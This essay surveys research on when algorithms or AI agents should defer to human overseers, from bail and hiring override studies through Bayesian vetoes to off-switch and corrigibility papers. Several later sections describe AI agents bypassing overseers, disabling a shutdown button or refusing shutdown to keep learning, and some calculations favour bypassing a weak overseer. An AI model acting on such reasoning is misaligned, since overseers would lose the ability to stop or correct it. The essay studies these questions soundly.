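Employers also have a selective-labels problem, because they don't see how rejected applicants would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. Half of the workers who left these jobs did so within 99 days. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

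Managers often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellows, a difference small enough to be chance.

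There was no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for quitting sooner by working faster. The researchers couldn't see job offers, however, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after the green ones turned the job down. The managers also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Unlike the hiring managers, bail judges who overrode more often were no worse than the rest, so the number of objections is a poor measure of an overseer's quality.

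Officers who supervise offenders can often override a risk score. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of the US federal system, found that nearly all overrides raised the person's risk level and that overrides made the predictions less accurate. McCafferty, in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, found that the original risk levels of young offenders in Ohio predicted reoffending better than the levels after overrides. These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to the officers, because a correct override looks like a false alarm if closer supervision prevents the crime.

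Fear of blame may partly explain why the federal overrides went in one direction. An officer who leaves someone at low risk may be blamed for a later crime, but few people notice unnecessary supervision. Albright (2025) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges expected less blame if the decision turned out badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail people, with little change in misconduct.

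An agent's "safe" rating could protect the engineer from blame in the same way. If she approves a plan the agent has rated safe, her approval may be weak evidence of what she thinks of it.

### Sales forecasts and X-rays

Overrides have a better record in sales forecasting. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where staff adjusted computer predictions of demand. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Staff were also too optimistic, so raising a forecast was less likely to help than lowering it.

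A likely explanation is that people make large adjustments when they know something specific, such as a promotion planned for next month, and small ones because they want to tinker. The promotion is a kind of broken-leg cue. An engineer who objects to one plan in fifty is more like someone making a large adjustment, although she can't name a specific fact behind her objection.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with professional radiologists. According to Angelova and colleagues, seeing an AI's predictions made the radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information. The radiologists tended to give the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two readings as independent although both came from the same X-ray. The engineer and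 the agent could make this second mistake if they have both read the same logs and take their agreement as strong confirmation.

Laboratory studies of people using algorithms have had similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which people predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still less accurately than the algorithm alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

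### Judging what AI systems do

These studies involved fairly simple algorithms or AI systems that are now old. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people on tasks involved in overseeing current AI systems, such as spotting deceptive answers, unsafe plans and false claims. They recruited 416 people online and collected their judgments on 3,957 items. At least three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

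The groups were right on 62.5% of the items when working without help, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have been right on 78.0%. Pairing people with a model offered more room for improvement than pairing two models, because the models' mistakes overlapped more.

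The 78.0% figure overstates what people knew. On a yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would be right on half of the model's mistakes, and a perfect chooser could use those lucky guesses too. The researchers also picked tasks on which models were right less than 70% of the time, which leaves out the many tasks models now do well.

Shi and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people. In one, Sonnet gave them up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often each group was right. The unaided groups appear twice because the two models made different mistakes.

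| Help from AI | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Parts of the task from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

When people saw a model's answers, their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's. People with help agreed with the model more often, so they were more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong, which is when an overseer is mainly needed.

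Sonnet's list often included the right answer, but people tended to miss it. In a set of tests about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right one. The order was random and nobody told them which answer was the model's top one, so the model's reasons may have persuaded them. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, so some of the differences could have other causes.

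The researchers also tried to choose automatically between the human and AI answers. Some methods took whichever answer had higher confidence, and others used the human answer only when the model seemed unsure. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best method for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than using only the better of the two sources. The model's confidence and the level of agreement among people were both too weakly related to who was right.

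### Which findings apply to overseers of AI agents

A company with several engineers could use the bail researchers' method to evaluate their vetoes. Suppose it assigns plans to engineers at random. One engineer vetoes 2 of every 100 plans, and 3% of the rest fail, which is about 2.9 failures. Another vetoes 12 of every 100, and 1% of the rest fail, which is about 0.9. His ten extra vetoes prevented about two failures. If 3% of the plans he let through had also failed, those vetoes would have prevented only about 0.3 failures, about as many as ten random vetoes would.

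This would show whether vetoes are worth having in general, but assessing one engineer would take far more data, as it would with ExpertTest. The bail researchers had about 600 cases per judge and could estimate what share of judges were good, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones. The company can't use seniority as a substitute, because experience didn't predict which judges were better.

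The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm probably doesn't carry over to engineers. The city built its risk score from local defendants' outcomes and updated it several times, whereas the agent's "safe" ratings may be untested. The judges also overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, much more often than an engineer who objects to one plan in fifty.

The effect of AI assistance is more likely to carry over, because the people in that study were doing an overseer's job with current models. They were not specialists, and an engineer with twelve years' experience may be harder to sway, but this is still another reason to record her opinion before she sees the agent's rating. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. The agent could likewise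 show the engineer the rehearsal logs and the comparison of records without its conclusion that the migration is safe.

Methods that consult a person only when the model is unsure also miss all of its confident mistakes. The agent was confident about Saturday's migration, so under such a rule it would not have asked the engineer. To find out how often she can catch such mistakes, the company would have to send her a random sample of the plans the agent is confident about.

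## How much weight an unexplained objection deserves

An AI agent can weigh an engineer's objection without understanding it, by comparing how often she objects to harmful plans with how often she objects to harmless ones.

Suppose the agent estimates a 2% chance that Saturday's migration will do harm. The company would lose 20 units from a harmful migration and 1 unit from stopping a harmless one. If the chance of harm is p, the expected loss is 20p from going ahead and 1 − p from stopping. Stopping is therefore better if p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, so at 2% the agent should go ahead.

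Then the engineer says, "Don't." Her record shows that she objects to 40% of harmful plans and 5% of harmless ones, which gives her objection a likelihood ratio of 8. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm after the objection = odds before × likelihood ratio

Her objection raises the odds of harm from 2 to 98 to 16 to 98, a 14% chance. The agent should stop, even though the migration is still probably safe. If she instead objected to 10% of harmful plans and 8% of harmless ones, her objection would raise the risk only to about 2.5%, and on accuracy alone the agent should proceed. The table shows what happens if an agent obeys each kind of overseer on 1,000 plans that it has rated at a 2% risk of harm.

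| | Objects to 40% of harmful, 5% of harmless | Objects to 10% of harmful, 8% of harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 1.25 |
| Risk after an objection | 14% | 2.5% |
| Harmful plans stopped (out of 20) | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless plans stopped (out of 980) | 49 | 78 |
| Result of obeying every objection | Saves 111 units | Loses 38 units |

The first overseer's objections are wrong about six times in seven, but they are still well worth obeying. With these costs, any objection with a likelihood ratio above 2.45 is enough to stop a plan with an estimated 2% chance of going wrong. The Spanish family doctors' sense of alarm had a ratio of 2.8, so an equally reliable feeling would be just enough.

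The result depends as much on the agent's risk estimate as on the overseer's record. If the agent had put the risk at 0.5%, her objection would have raised it only to 3.9%, and the agent would have gone ahead. An overconfident agent can do this calculation correctly and still ignore a good overseer. If the plans it rates at 0.5% actually cause harm 2% of the time, the agent should have stopped.

### Why a permission needs more

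After the migration, the agent refuses to wipe the old machines because it puts the chance of harm at 30%. The engineer has a good feeling about it and tells the agent to go ahead. If the costs are the same as before, the agent should proceed only if her approval brings the risk below 4.8%. The odds of harm must fall from 3:7 to 1:20, so she must be about 8.6 times as likely to approve a safe action as a harmful one.

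Approval from even the better of the two overseers is far from enough. If "go ahead" only means that she has no objection, she approves 95% of safe actions and 60% of harmful ones. She is therefore about 1.6 times as likely to approve a safe action as a harmful one, so her approval lowers the risk from 30% to 21%. Her objections are still valuable because they catch some harmful plans that the agent would have carried out, but her approval is weak evidence of safety because she misses most harmful plans. Even if she never objected to a safe action, she would have to catch more than 88% of harmful ones for her approval to be enough.

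A permission carries more weight if she gives it sparingly. Suppose she says "I've got a good feeling about this one" about only 30% of safe actions and 3% of harmful ones, and otherwise says nothing. She is then ten times as likely to say it about a safe action as about a harmful one, which is enough. An agent should therefore record her active approval separately from her silence. The Spanish doctors reported reassurance separately from alarm, but they felt it in three-quarters of visits, and it only about halved the risk. Reassurance of that quality would lower a 30% risk only to nearly 20%.

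The size of the gap depends on the possible losses. If someone could restore the old machines from another copy, so that wrongly wiping them meant a loss of 2 units rather than 20, the agent should go ahead whenever the risk is below 33%, and it wouldn't need her permission.

### When nobody knows her rates

Few companies would know an engineer's rates this precisely. If she has objected to 2 of the 5 harmful plans she has seen, her true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 85%. Even if the company knows she objects to exactly 5% of harmless plans, her likelihood ratio could be from 1 to 17.

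The agent can still average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be either of the two overseers in the table. On average, she then objects to 25% of harmful plans and 6.5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 3.8. Her objection raises the risk that the plan is harmful from 2% to 7.3%, so the agent should stop even if it isn't sure that she is a good overseer.

Doubt about an overseer weakens her approvals more than her objections. Suppose she seems to approve 95% of safe actions and only 5% of harmful ones, a ratio of 19, but there is a 10% chance that she has stopped reading the plans and approves everything. That possibility cuts the ratio to 6.6, which is too low to permit the wiping. A 10% chance that the first overseer objects at random to 5% of all plans would cut the ratio for her objections only from 8 to 7.3.

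Averaging requires the agent to say how likely each possibility is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a decision-maker can do without this. In their model, a person makes an estimate with advice from an AI, but the mathematics is the same if the agent decides and the engineer advises. The decision-maker knows everything about the two signals except how closely the adviser's signal follows the truth. They look for a rule that uses the advice, never does worse on average than ignoring it, whatever the adviser's quality turns out to be, and sometimes does better. Such a rule exists if and only if

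γ < δ × N

where

- *γ* is the highest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors.
- *δ* is the lowest plausible covariance between the adviser's signal and the truth.
- *N* is the share of the variation in the decision-maker's own signal that is noise.

If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and any advice with some minimum link to the truth will help. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the adviser has to be better or the decision-maker worse for the same guarantee to hold. For example, if a quarter of the variation in the agent's signal is noise and δ is 0.4, the guarantee fails once γ reaches 0.1. Someone who knew exactly how good the adviser was would benefit from any new information.

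Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with those of GPT-5 models from 2025. On 7,383 forecasts of public events, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Some of the first correlation may come from the events, since an unforeseeable outcome leads to similar errors in both sets of forecasts. The researchers tried to make the models more useful, for example by telling them to reason against the consensus. This made the correlation negative in only one case, where combining the human and model predictions reduced the squared error by about 6%.

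These forecasters mostly had access to the same public information, but an engineer who was there on a bad night years ago may make quite different mistakes from an agent. The guarantee is also a strict standard, and an agent that demanded one before listening to the engineer would ignore many objections that are worth obeying on average.

### When both have read the same logs

Two warnings are much stronger than one if they come from different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the second flag only repeats the first, the chance stays at 6.5%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

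The agent can make this mistake even with an accurate record of her objections. Suppose that 80% of harmful plans and 6% of harmless ones trigger a disk warning in the logs. The engineer objects to half of the plans with a warning and 2% of those without one, and has no other information about which plans are harmful. She will object to about 40% of harmful plans and 5% of harmless ones, like the better overseer in the table. But an agent that has already taken the warning into account learns nothing from her objection, because among plans that look equally risky to the agent, she is as likely to object to a harmless one as to a harmful one, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

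An agent can also make the opposite mistake. If it has read every log, it may assume that the person objecting is reacting to something in them, and dismiss an objection that came from her conversation with a colleague.

Double-counting shared knowledge can be worse than ignoring the advice. The framework models each party's knowledge as a set of small cues and measures what share of the adviser's cues the decision-maker already has. There, an AI advises a person, but the roles can again be reversed. If the agent already has less than half of the engineer's cues, it gains from her advice even if it wrongly treats all of them as new. If it has more than half, the same mistake makes its estimates worse when her advice is weak. Suppose the agent's own signal is as precise as its prior knowledge, the engineer's signal is a fifth as precise, and the agent already has 80% of her cues. The agent's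 average squared error is 0.50 without her advice, 0.52 if it double-counts and 0.498 if it allows for the overlap correctly, so it had little to gain from her advice.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that better models can make the problem worse. It studies the same kind of calculation as in the server example, which multiplies a model's probability by a person's error rates. If the model and the person use the same information, and the model already gives the best possible probability, any informative opinion from the person will push that probability away from the right value. The experiments fit this account. When people and a model labelled the same photographs, the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions. The best-calibrated version did give the best combined predictions when a model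 saw pictures of skin lesions and a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

### Asking again and waiting

If the engineer has time, the agent can ask her to review the plan again. Her second answer adds evidence only to the extent that she judges the plan afresh. If she did so with no memory of her first answer, two objections from the better overseer would have a combined likelihood ratio of 64 and raise the estimated risk from 2% to 57%. If she just repeats her first answer, the estimate stays at 14%.

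An objection should still carry some weight after she drops it. If she objects on Friday and has no objection on Saturday, the risk is still 9%, even if the two judgments are independent, because her silence is much weaker evidence than her objection. She would have to look at the plan two more times without objecting before the risk fell below 4.8%. By then the agent would have asked her four times, and she might just be tired of the question. An agent that keeps asking until she agrees, and then counts only her last answer, will proceed with plans it should have stopped.

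Waiting helps only if someone can learn something in the meantime. Suppose an hour's delay loses the company 0.05 units, and the engineer finds a harmless explanation for half of her false alarms within that hour and withdraws those objections. Since 86% of the migrations she objects to are harmless, the delay saves an average of 0.43 units per objection that the company would have lost by cancelling. But if she sometimes explains away a real fault, the delay may lose far more than it saves.

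An objection that is too weak to justify stopping can still justify a cheap check, as with the fuller rehearsal in the earlier example.

### Trusting an expert who doubts herself

Sometimes an engineer can give a probability, even if she can't explain it. Many philosophers have proposed that you should respond to an expert's probabilities by adopting them, a rule known as Reflection:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

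Here π stands for your probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. If you learn that the expert's probabilities are ρ, your probability for any claim q should be ρ(q).

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why Reflection fails for "modest" experts, who aren't sure that theirs is the opinion to follow. Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that her judgment is the best in the company. Under the supposition that her judgment is the best, the agent must be 100% sure that it is. But Reflection also requires the agent to adopt all her opinions under that supposition, so it must be only 80% sure of the same thing. An agent that follows Reflection therefore can't defer to anyone who might have such doubts, even though self-doubt is hardly a sign of incompetence.

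A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the engineer would have if she learned that she was the expert. This is too permissive, because an agent can satisfy it while deferring to someone whose actual opinions are always on the wrong side. Suppose the agent thinks a migration is equally likely to fail or succeed, and knows that the engineer will put 80% on success if it is going to fail and 80% on failure if it is going to succeed. If she learned that the opinion she holds is the expert one, she could work out what will happen, so the agent can satisfy New Reflection by deferring to her.

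Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between the two, which they call Total Trust:

E_π[X | E_P[X] ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and number t

E_π[X] is your estimate of X and E_P[X] is the expert's. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too. Your estimate has to be on the same side of t as the expert's, but the two don't have to be equal. For example, suppose the engineer will be 90% sure of failure if the migration is going to fail, and 80% sure of success if it is going to succeed. An agent that knows this will be certain of failure once it hears "90%", so it trusts her totally without adopting her figure.

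They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to two other conditions:

- Whatever decision you face, you expect to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using your own.
- You expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable in this sense if everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number.

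The second condition has to cover every such measure. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which you expect the expert to do better on every claim by the most common measure, the Brier score, but still shouldn't trust the expert totally.

Most experts deserve this trust only on some questions, and trust limited in this way can differ from Reflection even if the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose the engineer rates four equally likely kinds of plan. She is certain that the first will fail and the fourth will succeed, and she is right about both. She gives the second and third a 60% chance of failure, but only the second fails. An agent that hears "60%" should therefore put the risk at 50%. It can still trust her totally about failure, because two-thirds of the plans she puts at 60% or more do fail. The agent would do better to let her decide than to decide without her, but it would do best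 to hear her figure and correct it.

An agent with Total Trust in the engineer about harm can also sometimes act on a bare "don't" without any calculation. Suppose she objects whenever she thinks the risk is at least 4.8%. The agent will then put the risk at 4.8% or more when she objects, and below that when she doesn't, so it can do what she says. This assumes that she weighs the costs as the company does. If she would object at a 2% risk, her "don't" shows only that she thinks the risk is at least 2%.

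Whether the agent should trust her this far depends on its own estimate of the risk. When it gives plans a 2% chance of being harmful, it should hand the decision to the better overseer. Over 1,000 such plans, her mistakes would lead to losses of 289 units, compared with 400 if the agent went ahead every time. When it gives plans a 30% chance, her mistakes over 1,000 plans would lead to losses of 3,635 units, compared with 700 if the agent stopped every time. She is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second she would let through 180 harmful plans that the agent could have avoided by stopping every time.

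### Combining opinions without a track record

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that if neither the human nor the AI simply defers to the other, no rule for combining their probabilities is always safe. This includes averaging the probabilities and following whoever is more confident. The proof assumes that each party is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. A rule takes only the two parties' probabilities and returns a yes or no.

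An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent and the engineer each rate 100 risky plans.

| Number of plans | Agent's chance of failure | Engineer's chance of failure | Plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | 60 |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 10 |

The agent and the engineer are both calibrated. The agent gives 75 plans an 80% chance of failure, and 60 of them fail. It gives the other 25 a 40% chance, and 10 of them fail. The engineer's totals are the same. If each predicts failure whenever the probability is above 50%, each is right about 75 plans. But averaging their probabilities gives 60% for each of the 30 plans they disagree about, which means predicting failure for all 30 and being right about only 60 of the 100 plans. Following the more confident party gives the same result, and so does predicting failure whenever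 either of them does.

Peng and colleagues prove that a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party only if it always follows the same party. The only real exception is when the other party is certain, since a calibrated party that gives a probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because it may be far too high in the cases where the two disagree. An engineer's statement that she is "absolutely certain" qualifies only if she has never been wrong when she said it.

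The theorem rules out a guarantee for people who know how reliable each party is separately but not how the parties' opinions are related. It doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The server example doesn't, but knowing how the two opinions are related matters there too.

Peng and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem. The first is for the parties to judge independently, which is why a majority of jurors who judge separately can be more accurate than any one of them. The company can't count on this if the engineer and the agent read the same logs. The second is to learn from past cases when each party is reliable. In the invented example, the company could learn from a record of past plans that disputed plans never fail and that plans both parties rate at 40% always fail, and could then predict all 100 outcomes correctly.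 The likelihood ratio for the engineer's objections, measured among plans that the agent rates alike, provides a small part of this information.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that, in its model, no way of combining a person's answers with an AI's can beat the better of the two once their errors are correlated above a critical level. The model's predictions of team accuracy had correlations of 0.94 and 0.91 with the results on two sets of labelled images.

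What the company learns also depends on when it asks the engineer. It could train a system to assign each plan in advance to either her or the agent. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such a system makes the best choices only if it can identify the cases where the person is better, which it may be unable to do if she relies on information it doesn't have. Suppose that among plans of one type the agent is right more often than she is, except for the one in ten where a colleague has told her something. A system with access only to the logs can't pick out those plans, so it will assign the whole type to the agent. If she comments on every plan before anyone decides whom to follow, her objections can show which plans those are, but she will have to read them all.

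## Why an AI might defer even when it expects to be right

If accuracy were all that mattered, an agent should ignore an overseer who objects to harmless plans almost as often as to harmful ones. Many researchers still want AI systems to stop whenever a legitimate overseer tells them to, which is a central part of corrigibility. Some have tried to show that a well-designed agent would choose to stop, because stopping is the best way to give people what they want. Others argue that it should stop even if it calculates that going ahead would be better.

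### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

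| The robot's choice | Value if she would switch it off | Value if she would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait for her | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If she is rational and knows U, she lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

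Suppose a harmless migration is worth 1 unit, a harmful one −20 and a cancelled one 0, and the agent estimates a 2% risk of harm. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. Waiting for an engineer who can always recognize harmful migrations, and cancels them, has an expected value of 0.98. The agent therefore gains 0.40 on average by letting her decide, even though it is 98% sure that the migration is harmless.

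This works only because her decision depends on U. If lightning sometimes switched the robot off, waiting for the lightning would never beat the better of the other two options. An agent that regards the engineer's vetoes as random faults has no reason to let her keep the off switch.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Real overseers are less reliable. The better overseer from the earlier example objects to 40% of harmful plans and 5% of harmless ones, and waiting for her is worth 0.69, compared with 0.58 for bypassing her. The weaker one objects to 10% and 8%, and waiting for her is worth 0.54, so the agent does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. If the agent puts the risk below about 0.6%, it does better by bypassing even the better overseer.

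They also derive a formula for the gain from waiting, for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ²·S − |μ|·C

where

- *Δ* is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative.
- *μ* and *σ²* are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about U.
- *S* is how quickly her probability of letting the robot act rises, on average, as the action gets better.
- *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess.

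The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. Suppose she allows an action worth 1 73% of the time and an action worth −1 27% of the time, and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot expects U to be 1 with a standard deviation of 1, Δ is about −0.13 and it should act at once. If the standard deviation is 2, Δ is about 0.21 and it should wait for her decision.

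In this model, the robot defers to a fallible person only if it is unsure enough about what she wants. Designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off.

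A robot that works for someone for a long time can also learn from her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it gradually learns what she wants and disobeys when she seems to have made a mistake. In the long run, it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one. The worse her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

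### Agents with the wrong model of people

These results favour disobedience only if the robot understands people correctly. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that ignored some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

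A sensible order can look like a mistake when the agent's model of a person's preferences leaves something out. Suppose the model assumes that the engineer cares only about how many records move. Whatever she prefers, the model then implies that the best order is to move either all of them or none, so the agent will always treat an order to move half as an error. But she may want half moved because that is as many as her colleagues can check on Monday. If her reason is tacit, she can't tell the agent what its model is missing.

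Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten, in their simulation) regardless of its own assessment of them. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it received. With their preferred learning method, the robot should nearly always find that it would have. If the check often fails, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. The researchers advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

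Some errors are harder for an AI to detect in itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI whose programmers may have typed a minus sign as a plus. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance of the sign error, which would make the AI value the bad outcome at +54. An AI with the error expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the human wants, so no order can change its decision. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the AI treats the command as information about the human's preferences and still prefers to continue. The −50 outcome happens in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from the other cases.

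A stop that doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning works better. The human orders the safe action, and a sound AI obeys. If the AI starts on the risky action instead, she shuts it down. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The protection disappears if the AI can avoid situations in which the button works. Carey tries giving the AI a large reward for shutting down, but then even a sound AI shuts down and does nothing useful. Another repair gives the AI a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down, so that it has no preference either way. A trivial benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts, is then enough reason for the AI to dismantle the button.

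Carey judges these designs by conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. A corrigible AI system should:

- have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button;
- have no incentive to stop people pressing it;
- have no incentive to press it itself;
- create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

Each condition fails in at least one of Carey's examples. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something easier to get right than the AI's whole understanding of human values, such as one small module that people have verified.

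### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a more general version of this the problem of fully updated deference.

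*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the off-switch game's argument for deference with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer lunges for the off switch, it infers that blue paperclips were wrong. It could guess between the other two, but letting the programmer switch it off seems better, because people will then go after whatever they really want. However, the AI would do better still to refuse to be switched off, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make those.

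The AI's rule for learning about human values allows only bad answers, such as a universe of paperclips or one of staples, and people want neither. With more evidence, the AI becomes surer which answer fits best, but it never learns that the rule is wrong.

An agent of this kind defers only while it expects to learn something from the engineer that it can't learn any other way. Her tacit knowledge may keep it deferring for longer, because it can't get that knowledge by asking. But it may learn to predict her objections from her record. It then learns nothing new from an objection, even if she is objecting to a flaw in the agent's goal.

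Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch game, disputed this in an exchange that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports. He argued that a rule for learning values is much easier to get right than the values themselves, just as it is easier to write a correct method for finding square roots than to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. He also maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that learning rules are real progress. But he replied that people would need to stop the AI only if its rule were flawed, and that in that case it wouldn't let them. If he is right, uncertainty about values protects people least when the AI's learning has gone wrong.

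### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is for old or new versions. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

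| Her computer | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for her decision. On version 1.0, code of an unknown kind is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses, which yields 0. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The AI does better if it runs old code at once and waits for the person's decision only when the code is new. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Old code now yields 3 or −1, and new code yields 0 or 5, so the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The best policy therefore has the AI bypass a perfectly rational person half of the time, even though they want exactly the same thing.

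Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In the same example, if she didn't know her version, she would say yes to everything. That would average 0.5, and no other policy would do better, so the AI would lose nothing by always waiting for her answer. Once she knows her version, her answers are very useful for new code, because she blocks the −5 and allows the 5. But she gets old code wrong, blocking the 3 and allowing the −1, so the AI now has a reason not to ask her about it. The AI deferred more when she knew less, but she was approving everything then, so how often an AI asks is a poor measure of how much control people have.

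A simple remedy is for the AI to tell the engineer which kind of code it has. She would then allow only the compatible combinations, worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. The engineer can't put her hunch into words, so the AI would have to tell her what it has observed. But an AI that has read millions of log lines can't pass them all on, and Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can reduce deference in some cases.

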